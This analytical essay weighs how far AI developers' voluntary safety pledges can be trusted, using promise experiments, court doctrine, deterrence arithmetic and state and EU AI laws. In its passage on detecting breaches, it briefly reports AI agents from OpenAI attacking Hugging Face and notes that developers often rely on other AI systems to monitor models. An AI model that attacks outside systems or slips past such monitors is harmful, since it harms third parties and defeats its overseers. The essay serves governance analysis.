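That comparison doesn't account for how cooperative the players were to begin with. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio, which is the share of eventual cooperators who had promised to cooperate divided by the share of non-cooperators who had promised to.

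| Experiment | How the promise arose | Cooperators who had promised | Non-cooperators who had promised | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg | In B's own words | 64% | 43% | 1.5 |
| | On a printed sheet | 89% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Ismayilov and Potters | A could have asked but did not | 86% | 50% | 1.7 |
| | A had no way to ask | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| | A asked | 97% | 94% | 1.0 |
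| Casal and colleagues | Optional, for a fee | 37% | 11% | 3.3 |
| | Optional and free | 79% | 34% | 2.4 |
| | Compulsory | 93% | 59% | 1.6 |

In all three experiments, the ratio is lowest where a promise was easiest to make or hardest to avoid. Knowing that a player had promised to pass raised the chance that they would pass from 58 to 82 percent in the game with a fee, but only from 69 to 78 percent in the compulsory version.

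These ratios are approximate. Those for Ismayilov and Potters come from groups of 23 to 61 people, and a few different decisions would change their order. The calculation also counts everyone who cooperated as sincere. Some may have cooperated only because they had promised, and to that extent the ratios reflect the constraining effect of the promise as well as selection.

### Why the studies disagree

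Belot and colleagues found that volunteered promises were far more reliable than prompted ones, while Ismayilov and Potters found hardly any difference. This may be because the prompts came from a presenter with nothing at stake in the first study and from the promiser's partner in the second. A partner who asks for a promise is hinting that they will rely on it, which might make breaking it feel worse.

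The order of events may matter more. The presenter questioned only players who had already passed up the chance to promise. In the trust game, A asked first, so the promises came both from people who would have volunteered them and from people who would have stayed silent. When A had no way to ask, 70 percent of B's promised. Of those who promised, 57 percent rolled, as did a third of those who stayed silent. If asking turned nearly all the silent people into promisers and changed nobody's conduct, B's would keep about 51 percent of the promises A asked for. They kept 50 percent. On this reading, the results of both studies are consistent with asking changing what people say but not what they do, though the silent group had only nine people in it.

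Casal and colleagues found that requiring people to make a promise can change what they do. Players passed 61 percent of the time without promises and 69 percent when they had to make one, while the optional and paid versions made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people who have had to take a position want to act consistently with it, or that players read the requirement as a sign that cooperation is expected. An effect of that size could easily have gone undetected in the smaller studies. Ismayilov and Potters calculated that they would have needed about 758 pairs to confirm the six-point difference in cooperation between their two main groups.

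The compulsory version also put only mild pressure on players, because they could honestly promise to take the money, and 19 percent did. A developer facing a hostile legislature can hardly announce that it will skip its safety tests. It is more like the players whom the presenter questioned on camera, so the game show result is probably the better guide to how little an extracted pledge reveals. The experiment by Casal and colleagues still gives some reason to extract pledges.

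### When silence is informative

Silence becomes more informative as pledges become less so. In the assumed example, 2 percent of sincere developers and 10 percent of insincere ones stay silent under pressure. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the estimated probability that a developer is sincere from 40 to 12 percent. But only about 7 percent of all developers stay silent.

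This inference is fragile because it depends on the small share of sincere developers who would not pledge under pressure. If that share is 5 percent instead of 2, the chance that a silent developer is sincere roughly doubles, to 25 percent. If one sincere developer in five refuses on principle, the chance is 57 percent, and silence becomes evidence of sincerity.

In the experiments, too, people who made no promise varied in how often they cooperated. Ismayilov and Potters found that, of the B's who promised nothing, one in nine cooperated when A could have asked for a promise but did not, and three in nine when A had no way to ask. Among the B's who could write freely in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, ten of the 18 who made no promise cooperated. In the game for five, players who stayed silent passed 39 percent of the time if promising was free and 52 percent if it cost money. Other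 players did not adjust for the fee, and in both versions put the chance that a silent player would pass at between 42 and 45 percent.

An observer should check that a developer had a real opportunity to pledge, and could have done so easily, before counting its silence against it. The developer may not make the kind of product the pledge covers, nobody may have invited it to sign, or its lawyers may have objected to one clause. A developer that publishes its reasons for refusing and offers a narrower promise that it says it can keep should not be counted as silent.

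### How far individuals stand for companies

Companies may be worse than individuals at keeping their word, because they make decisions in groups. In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) had individuals and two-person teams play the dollar version of the trust game, with teammates discussing each decision in a chat. Teams made clear promises about as often as individuals (56 and 57 percent of the time) but kept only 27 percent of them, while individuals kept 60 percent. Teams that could send no messages cooperated 21 percent of the time, so teams that promised to cooperate were only slightly more likely to do so.

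The researchers think that talking over the decision helps teammates justify the selfish choice. Concern for a teammate's earnings does not seem to be the reason, because when one member decided alone for both, cooperation was higher than among individuals. A board discussing whether an expensive pledge still makes sense could justify dropping it in the same way, although its members have names, reputations and legal duties, unlike the anonymous students.

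Companies also replace the people who made their promises. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, let pairs of students exchange messages, then gave half of them a new partner. Only the student who had to choose whether to cooperate knew about any switch. Students who had promised to cooperate did so 73 percent of the time if they kept the same partner. With a new partner, they did so 54 percent of the time, about as often as students who had promised nothing, even though they knew someone else had made the new partner the same promise and that the partner expected just as much. A new chief executive may feel as little bound by a predecessor's pledge, and the likelihood ratio was evidence about the predecessor anyway.

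Companies probably keep promises for different reasons than people in a laboratory do. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun of Charness and Dufwenberg's original experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove any worry about what an onlooker might think. The results barely changed, which suggests that the participants kept their promises for internal reasons such as guilt. Companies have reputations and regulators to think about instead, so how often students keep promises is weak evidence of how often companies do. The fall in the likelihood ratio is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that insincere parties find it worthwhile to promise.

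Evidence from companies supports the idea that timing matters. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied American electric utilities in Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to cut greenhouse gas emissions, from 1995 to 2000. The industry had set up the programme with the government to pre-empt climate legislation, and the programme had no penalties for members that did nothing. Members as a whole did not cut emissions significantly more than non-members; only those that joined near the start did.

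Early joiners were more reliable than late joiners even though they were under more political pressure in their states and depended more on regulators, so pressure does not always make a pledge less informative. This is probably because a utility that deals with the same regulator every year has a reason to keep its pledge as well as sign it. Late joiners could get much of what they wanted, the respectability of membership, just by signing. Early joiners had also begun to make environmental improvements before they joined. Pressure weakens a pledge as a signal most when signing is enough to end the pressure.

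### Dating a pledge

To judge a pledge by its timing, an observer has to establish when the developer made it and what pressure the developer was under at the time. Companies often announce the same promise several times, so the relevant date is when the developer first committed to these terms. If a later version adds a deadline or removes an exit clause, that change has its own date. For example, OpenAI's board defined its safety committee's powers in September 2024, but OpenAI first promised California in October 2025 that the committee would keep its power to halt releases.

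The next step is to list the lawsuits, subpoenas, hearings, votes on bills, accidents and announcements by rivals in the six weeks or so before that date. The list should also include events already scheduled for the following weeks, because a hearing can exert pressure before it takes place. Large developers are nearly always facing some event like these, though. If a developer faces one in three out of every four six-week periods, finding one shortly before the pledge is weak evidence that it prompted the pledge. The evidence is stronger if the developer had refused to make the same pledge a few months earlier, or if the pledge closely follows the wording of a particular critic's demands.

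The best guide to the denominator, P(pledge | insincere), is who else pledged. If every developer facing the same bill signed, including some with a record of broken promises, it must be close to 1. If half of them refused, it is probably much lower. A useful comparison is with developers that made the same pledge before anyone had proposed the bill, or that the bill would not have covered, because they had less to gain. The order of signing is also worth checking, as it was with the utilities, unless everyone signed at a single event.

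The observer can then roughly estimate how much a developer would lose by not pledging. Suppose a bill would cost the developer $200 million, and the pledge would reduce its chance of passing from 30 percent to 20 percent. Not pledging would then cost the developer $20 million on average. An insincere developer will pledge if making the promise and later breaking it would cost less than that, which is almost certainly true of a vague promise on a website.

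This calculation has to be done separately for each part of the pledge, because pressure rarely applies to all of it. If legislators wanted annual reports, and the developer offers annual reports and outside inspections, the offer of reports reveals very little about the developer. The offer of inspections reveals more, since an insincere developer could have satisfied the legislators without it. This assumes that the legislators' demands were public and that the developer did not expect to bargain the inspections away.

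If a developer repeats its pledge unprompted after the bill has failed, it is acting without that pressure, so the second pledge adds evidence that the first did not provide. With the assumed numbers, and treating the second pledge as independent evidence, this would raise the estimate from 42 to 74 percent.

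## Estimating what a breach would cost

A promiser that looks only to its own interests will keep a pledge if breaking it would cost at least as much as it would gain:

d(eF + R) + C ≥ G

G is the gain from breaking the pledge, d is the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and e is the chance that someone then enforces the pledge. F is the legal penalty, and R is the monetary value of lost reputation, staff and customers. C is any cost that the breach triggers automatically.

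The formula multiplies F by both d and e because the developer incurs F only if someone detects the breach and then pursues it. R is multiplied only by d because customers can leave without going to court. The formula should use the developer's own estimates at the time it is deciding whether to break the pledge, since a developer that wrongly expects to get away with a breach will go ahead.

The formula describes an insincere developer. In the earlier example, such developers kept 10 percent of their pledges without enforcement and 70 percent with it. Estimating the cost of a breach helps an observer judge which of those rates better fits a real pledge.

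### Putting a figure on each term

The gain from breaking a pledge is easiest to estimate for one temptation at a time. Suppose a developer has promised two months of safety tests before every release, and its next model would bring in $50 million of profit a month. Skipping the tests would gain it $100 million, plus the value of any lead over rivals, minus its expected losses from selling a more dangerous product. The gain can grow long after the pledge, especially in a race with competitors. Patell and Guest add that the threat of losses from breaking a pledge reassures nobody unless those losses exceed the gain that even an aggressive party would see, because such a party could otherwise feign restraint and wait.

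Outsiders are almost certain to detect a broken promise to publish something by a given date, but much less likely to detect a breach of a promise about what happens inside the company. The California Attorney General's Office notes in its November 2026 complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later, though OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity in June. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests or on prompts to restrain them. If a developer overlooks its own breach, outsiders may learn of it only from a victim.

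The chance of enforcement depends partly on how clearly a pledge is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". A prosecutor has less reason to sue if they must first win an argument about what the wording means. The chance of enforcement also depends on the enforcer's staff and money. In November 2026, as Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reported, New York's attorney general set up a unit for AI cases, which should make enforcement more likely there.

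The legal maximum is only a starting point for estimating F. An observer also needs to estimate the likely number of violations and the share of the maximum that a court would probably impose, then add legal fees and the cost of obeying an injunction, which can exceed the fine. Delay lowers the estimate. If a company discounts future costs by 15 percent a year, a fine it will pay in three years counts for about two-thirds as much as one it pays today.

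R is the hardest to estimate. The best evidence is usually how many customers and employees left after a similar breach, minus those who would have left because of the conduct even without a pledge. R also depends on whether customers have a better alternative. When California sued OpenAI, the company said the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). If customers believe that, R will be smaller.

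C is zero for most pledges. It is positive only if the developer has arranged in advance to lose something without anyone having to prove a case, for example by depositing money that it gets back only once an inspector certifies the tests.

### A worked example

SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI models, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the developer that promised two months of tests would commit one violation by skipping them. Let d and e both be 0.5, C be zero and G be $100 million. The developer keeps its promise only if

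0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + R) ≥ 100

so R must be at least $199.5 million. The expected fine is only $250,000, a quarter of one percent of the gain, and reputation has to do nearly all the work.

| Change to the example | Reputational loss needed |
|---|---|
| None | $199.5 million |
| No fine at all | $200 million |
| Fine of $3 million instead of $1 million | $198.5 million |
| Enforcement certain once someone detects the breach | $199 million |
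| Detection certain | $99.5 million |
| $60 million lost automatically | $79.5 million |

Making detection certain halves the reputational loss needed to deter a breach, whereas tripling the fine or making enforcement certain barely changes it. When fines are small, better inspection therefore deters far more than tougher prosecution. Without any reputational loss, the fine would have to reach $400 million, equal to 400 violations at California's maximum.

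A large company could lose $199.5 million from a fairly small drop in sales. If a developer sells $20 billion of services a year and half of each lost sale would have been profit, an expected loss of that size means expecting to lose about $400 million in sales, or 2 percent of one year's revenue. A scandal with victims could easily reduce sales by that much. A skipped test that harmed nobody is much less likely to, and most breaches of a testing pledge would probably be of that kind.

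### From press statements to forfeited money

Breaking a pledge can harm whoever made it in several ways. They are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with those that depend most on someone choosing to react.

A press statement usually has only R behind it. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that explicit statements of commitment cannot show ethical intent on their own, because they are informative only if the companies that make them also tend to act on them. A published policy is a little stronger because critics can compare it with the company's conduct and employees may have built their work around it, though the company can still rewrite it.

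Both kinds of statement can also lead to liability for deception. California's Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business statements and allows public prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 per violation. A court may count thousands of violations, so the total can far exceed $1 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 242,000 violations of this law and a related one. A reasonable estimate of F under such a law could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

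Deception law punishes a company for misleading people, and breaking a promise is not always misleading. A promise such as "We will test our models in secure environments" is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to keep it, which is hard to prove. A claim about current practice, such as "We test our models in secure environments," may already be false when the company publishes it. California's suit against OpenAI therefore concentrates on assurances about safeguards that OpenAI said it already had, and it alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. Florida's June 2026 suit also includes deceptive-practices claims and seeks civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

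Investors have a similar claim under securities law if a false statement about safety misled them and cost them money. The sums can be very large, because even a small fall in a large company's share price adds up across all its shares. But American judges often dismiss suits over general aspirations, holding that no reasonable investor would rely on them, so vague wording protects the company here too.

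Breaking a pledge is riskier for a company when a statute requires it to follow its own policy, since a prosecutor then needs to prove only the breach. The new state AI laws work this way.

A contract lets the other party sue over a breach, and that party may have more to gain than a prosecutor. But courts normally award only what the other party lost, which can be far less than the promiser gained. If a developer breaks a promise to a customer to test a model, and the model works well, the customer may have lost nothing. American courts also generally refuse to enforce damages agreed in advance if they are plainly a punishment. A court order is firmer than a contract because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

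Some arrangements penalize a breach without a lawsuit. A developer can deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks its promise, or give someone else the right to remove its directors. That right is less automatic than it looks, however, if the board that holds it has mostly the same members as the board it oversees, as at OpenAI. A developer can also take a step that makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, a company that promises not to train models on its customers' old records could delete the records. This makes G small instead of making the penalty large.

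This order reflects how each cost arises, not how large it is, so a source lower in the order can cost a company more than one above it. After the Hugging Face attack, California sued under its general unfair competition law, whose penalties could add up, rather than under the statute it had written for AI.

### The laws in December 2026

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine | Who can seek it |
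|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The state attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

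As far as the public record shows, no developer had paid a penalty under any of them.

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in the law's AGORA database entry, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer violates the law if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor can therefore enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary policy.

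But the developer writes the framework and can change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which nobody has to approve. A developer that finds a promise too burdensome can apparently drop it before explaining why, as long as the new framework still covers the topics the law requires. This is probably the law's most important exit clause for anyone relying on a developer's framework. The 30-day rule mainly raises R, because it makes the retreat public.

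SB 53's scope is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and otherwise only in limited circumstances. These definitions help explain why the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

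SB 53 may do more to help detect breaches than to punish them. It protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check what the companies say. California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation to make this work, so for now observers should not assume that d is high.

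New York's law closely follows California's. It also penalizes a developer for not complying with its own framework, and it gives private parties no right to sue (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026)). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in the state (New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026)). The fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026)). That is trivial to a developer with half a billion dollars in revenue. The filing rule would matter more if New York used it to stop the developer from operating.

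Illinois's law goes further on detection. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it is the first in the United States to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the worked example, an audit that made detection certain would raise the expected cost of a breach by as much as an additional $100 million of reputational loss would.

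The EU's fines are much larger. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of 3 percent is $600 million. With d and e at 0.5, the expected fine is $150 million, which exceeds the $100 million gain even without any reputational loss. If the fine were a fifth of the maximum, the expected fine would not offset the gain by itself, but it would lower the reputational loss needed to do so from $199.5 million to $140 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing the European market for a few months could cost more than the fine.

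Under the Act, all providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Breaking a pledge is punishable only if doing so also breaches one of these duties. But when the Commission is considering action over a systemic risk, a provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. An observer should therefore check whether the Commission has made a promise binding before treating it as more than a published policy.

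These penalties could all change while a pledge is in force. SB 53 gives way to federal law, and a federal executive order threatens litigation against states over AI rules, including disclosure requirements (Bloomberg Government, *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*). In California, the pressure is toward stricter rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

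### Whoever can waive the penalty

A penalty deters a developer only if whoever can enforce it would rather do so than make a deal. Suppose a developer has agreed to forfeit $150 million if it releases a model without two months of tests, and skipping the tests would gain it $100 million. The penalty exceeds the gain, but whether the pledge is safe also depends on who receives the money and who can waive the penalty.

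If a customer receives the penalty money and is the only one who can waive the penalty, it will want nearly $150 million to do so. The developer would pay at most $100 million, so they make no deal and the developer runs the tests. If the money goes to a charity but the customer can still waive the penalty, the same penalty no longer deters a breach. The customer gains nothing by enforcing it and might waive it for a $5 million discount, which would leave the developer $95 million better off.

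Whoever has the right to enforce a pledge will do so if the gain, minus the cost of enforcing it, exceeds what the developer offers in a settlement. Public officials rarely keep the fines they collect, but enforcement may win them votes and a reputation for toughness. However, the state may lose jobs, tax revenue or the company's cooperation. A quick settlement that includes new promises can suit both sides, but those promises may have the same weakness as the old ones.

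California's memorandum with OpenAI is exposed to this problem, since the attorney general can waive its terms and the concessions he obtained include a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. An official who has publicly celebrated that promise might hesitate to antagonise the company. Attorney General Bonta's conduct in 2026 is some evidence against this worry. He opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. Observers should therefore raise their estimate of e for conspicuous incidents in California, though they have less reason to do so for breaches that make no headlines.

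A pledge is more credible if more than one party can enforce it, as with OpenAI's promises to both California and Delaware. Advocacy groups are trying to become enforcers too, and on 12 November 2026 four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that law, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. If the groups meet that requirement, an attorney general's decision to settle would no longer end enforcement.

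Legislators can also renegotiate penalties. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the state reduced them before the law took effect. Anyone who had judged a developer's pledge by the original figure would have overestimated F for a first violation by a factor of ten.

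Removing the power to waive the penalty would solve the problem, but a developer that discovered a promised test was dangerous would then be under pressure to run it anyway. For most pledges, it would be better to let the holder grant a waiver but require it to publish its reasons.

### Trials with smokers and savers

Researchers have tested commitment devices most thoroughly on individuals. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account where they could deposit their own money for six months. If they then passed a urine test for nicotine and its by-products, they got the money back. Otherwise, the bank gave it to charity.

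Only 11 percent of the smokers accepted the offer. But smokers who received it, including those who refused, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the offer had no effect on those who refused it, the account raised quitting among those who accepted by roughly 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). This effect is large, but the smokers who accepted were probably unusual.

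*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports another Philippine trial, in which a bank offered customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28 percent accepted. After a year, average balances among everyone offered it had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

The review *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2010) distinguishes hard commitments, which carry an economic penalty, from soft ones, whose consequences are mainly psychological. It defines a commitment device as a restriction that a person wants for its own sake, with no strategic purpose towards other people. That would exclude most company pledges made under pressure, because companies make them to influence a regulator, judge or customer.

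The difference matters for G because the smokers wanted to quit and feared their own weakness, so a modest deposit could be enough. An insincere developer doesn't want to keep its pledge, so the penalty has to outweigh the whole gain. The trial also had a cheap, clear test, so d was high for anyone who took it. No comparable test exists for whether a company took a safety review seriously. The bank also had no reason to bargain with a smoker who failed, while a regulator often has several reasons to bargain with a developer.

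The low take-up is more likely to carry over. If only one smoker in nine would risk a deposit on quitting, which many smokers say they want to do, few companies are likely to volunteer a large one, and most of those that do will already have expected to keep their word. A voluntary deposit is therefore good evidence of sincerity, but its success among volunteers would be weak evidence of what happens when a regulator demands one from every company. For companies that would never have volunteered, the observer has to ask again whether the deposit is larger than the gain from breaking the pledge and whether anyone can be talked into returning it.

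## Promises made during a lawsuit or investigation

Defendants have a reason to promise that they will stop a challenged practice, and American courts have spent more than seventy years working out how far to believe them. Federal courts may decide only live disputes, so if someone sues only to stop a practice and the practice has ended for good, the case is moot and the court must dismiss it. The voluntary cessation doctrine covers when a defendant can make a case moot by choosing to stop.

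In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government objected that John Hancock was a director of three pairs of competing companies. Soon after it sued, he resigned from one board in each pair, and the defendants told the court they did not intend to revive the overlaps. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the case moot, because dismissing it would have left them free to start again.

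*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) involved a less cooperative defendant. Laidlaw ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina and had repeatedly put more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. When environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, Laidlaw quickly settled with the state, promising to make "every effort" to comply. It exceeded the mercury limit 13 more times after the groups sued. It later complied, then closed the plant and argued that the case was moot. The Supreme Court held that the case would be moot only if it was "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. The closure did not settle the question, because Laidlaw still held its permit.

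A defendant that stops the challenged conduct and asks for dismissal has to prove that it will not resume. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024) that otherwise a defendant could stop, win a dismissal, start again, and repeat the cycle whenever someone sued. A developer that promises restraint to defeat a bill creates the same problem, because defeating the bill removes the pressure that led to the promise.

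### Two promises compared

Nike sued Already, a small shoe company, in 2009, and Already asked the court in response to declare Nike's Air Force 1 trademark invalid. Four months later, Nike promised not to sue over Already's designs and asked the court to dismiss the whole dispute. The Supreme Court approved the dismissal in *Already v. Nike* (2013, reproduced on FindLaw), largely because of the promise's wording. Nike "unconditionally and irrevocably" gave up any claim or demand over Already's current and past designs and any "colorable imitations" (close copies) of them. The promise also protected Already's distributors and customers, and it covered shoes Already had not yet made.

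The judges found it hard to imagine a shoe that would infringe the trademark and still fall outside this promise. Nike had told them that no such shoe was likely, and courts can stop a party from reversing a position that has won it a case. Nike's opponent, Already, could still have kept the case going by showing concrete plans for a shoe that the promise did not cover, but it offered none, even when a judge asked at the hearing.

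The company Already objected that large companies could use such promises to bully small rivals without letting a court examine their trademarks. The Court replied that the strategy is risky, because an owner who lets others use a trademark too freely can lose it. Nike therefore took a risk by making the promise, even if it never broke it.

The FBI made a much narrower promise in a lawsuit over the No Fly List, which bars people from flying to, from or within the United States. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued in 2013 over his place on the list. He alleged that the government had listed him partly because of his religion, and that FBI agents had offered to help him get off the list if he informed on members of his mosque. The government removed him in 2016 without explanation. It later gave the court a declaration that it would not relist him "based on the currently available information".

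Those words ruled out relisting Fikre for what he had already done, but not for going back to the mosque or again refusing to become an informant. That was where he most needed protection, because his complaint was about that kind of treatment.

The government also argued that it had left Fikre off the list for years, during which he had presumably mixed freely with other worshippers. The Court gave this little weight because Fikre might have avoided them for fear of being listed again, and a defendant can always wait for a better moment to resume its conduct. But the Court did not require the government to admit wrongdoing, and Nike had not admitted any either.

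Good conduct during a lawsuit is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose 98 percent of sincere defendants and 90 percent of insincere ones behave well while a judge is watching. Good conduct then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. If the shares are 95 and 40 percent once the case is over, the ratio is about 2.4, so one year of good conduct after the lawsuit would be stronger evidence than several years during it.

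### What an observer can borrow

The cases suggest some questions that apply well beyond courtrooms:

- Does the promise cover everything in the complaint, including similar conduct in future? Nike's did, and the FBI's did not.
- Can the promiser withdraw the promise on its own?
- What has the promiser kept that would make it easy to start again? Laidlaw kept its permit, and an AI developer might keep a model it has withdrawn from sale.
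- Has the good conduct continued since the pressure ended?

The burden of proof is also useful here. An observer with no other information should assume that the conduct could resume, and look to the developer for evidence that it won't.

The test, however, decides only whether a court still has power to hear a case, and was not designed to measure sincerity. In *W. T. Grant*, the Supreme Court ruled that the courts could still hear the case but upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction, because the government had not shown enough danger that the overlaps would return. In deciding whether to issue an injunction, judges may consider whether the defendant's stated intentions are genuine, how effectively it has stopped, and how serious its past violations were. Those factors are closer to what an observer wants to know. A dismissal doesn't prove sincerity either, because Nike's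 promise would have bound the company even if it had regretted making it the next day.

"Absolutely clear" is also too strict a standard for deciding how much to trust a company. Hardly any AI developer's voluntary pledge would meet it, yet some pledges are much more likely to last than others. And the doctrine matters only when a plaintiff wants to change what the defendant does next, because a promise to stop doesn't end a claim for money over past harm.

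Critics say that lower courts apply the test too gently to governments. In *The Point Isn't Moot* (2019), Joseph Davis and Nicholas Reaves argue that many judges presume that officials who change a policy during a lawsuit are acting in good faith. One federal appeals court, in *Sossamon v. Lone Star State of Texas* (2009), reasoned that officials are public servants rather than self-interested private parties. Fikre's case supports the critics. A trial judge dismissed it twice, first because the government had removed him from the list and then because of the declaration. An appeals court elsewhere in the country accepted a similar government declaration in another citizen's case.

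The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Fikre* that governments bear the same burden as private defendants to show that they can't reasonably be expected to resume the conduct they were sued over. Some government promises still deserve more trust because the changes are hard to undo. A legislature that repeals a law has to pass another one to bring it back, whereas an official who ends a practice by memo can restart it the same way. Most AI developers' safety policies are closer to memos than to laws in how easily they can be reversed.

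### Teenage users and sexualised images

In several recent cases, AI developers promised changes within days of a lawsuit or the opening of an investigation.

| Developer | Complaint or inquiry | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Megan Garcia sued on 22 October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son | Same day: changes to its models to make suggestive content less likely for under-18s | More families sued |
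| Character.AI | Lawsuits continued, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 | 29 October 2025: no open-ended chats for under-18s, "no later than November 25" | The ban took effect on schedule |
| OpenAI | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued on 26 August 2025 over his suicide | 2 September 2025: parental controls "within the next month" | OpenAI released them on 29 September |
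| xAI | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and California announced one on 14 January | 14 January 2026: measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing | Reporters still obtained sexualised images from the Grok chatbot |

Garcia and the Raines wanted damages, so no promise could have ended their cases, but one could still reassure regulators, legislators and customers. A promise was also fairly safe to make, because American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. The rule is sensible, since companies might otherwise put off repairs, but it means that a promise made during a lawsuit is a weaker signal of commitment.

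OpenAI kept its promise to release parental controls, a few days before the deadline, but it had not promised how well they would work. In October 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, got around them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. OpenAI had warned that people could bypass the controls if they tried. In mid-September, it had also promised, without setting a deadline, to estimate users' ages and give those who seemed to be under 18 a more restricted version. It began doing so widely in January 2026.

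At the time, California's attorney general said he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's actions since the Raine suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Florida sued in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued in October, demanding strong safeguards. These are allegations, and even if they are true, OpenAI may have kept every promise in the table, since it could have delivered the controls on time and still left many teenagers at risk.

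The Nike and FBI cases help to explain the difference between Character.AI's two promises. In 2024 the company offered to make its conversations with minors safer, which left it free to decide how safe was enough. A year later it offered to end the kind of conversation the families were suing over by a fixed date. An outsider could check this by opening an account as a 15-year-old. The main gap is that the company's own age checks determine who counts as a minor, so a teenager who passes for an adult can keep chatting.

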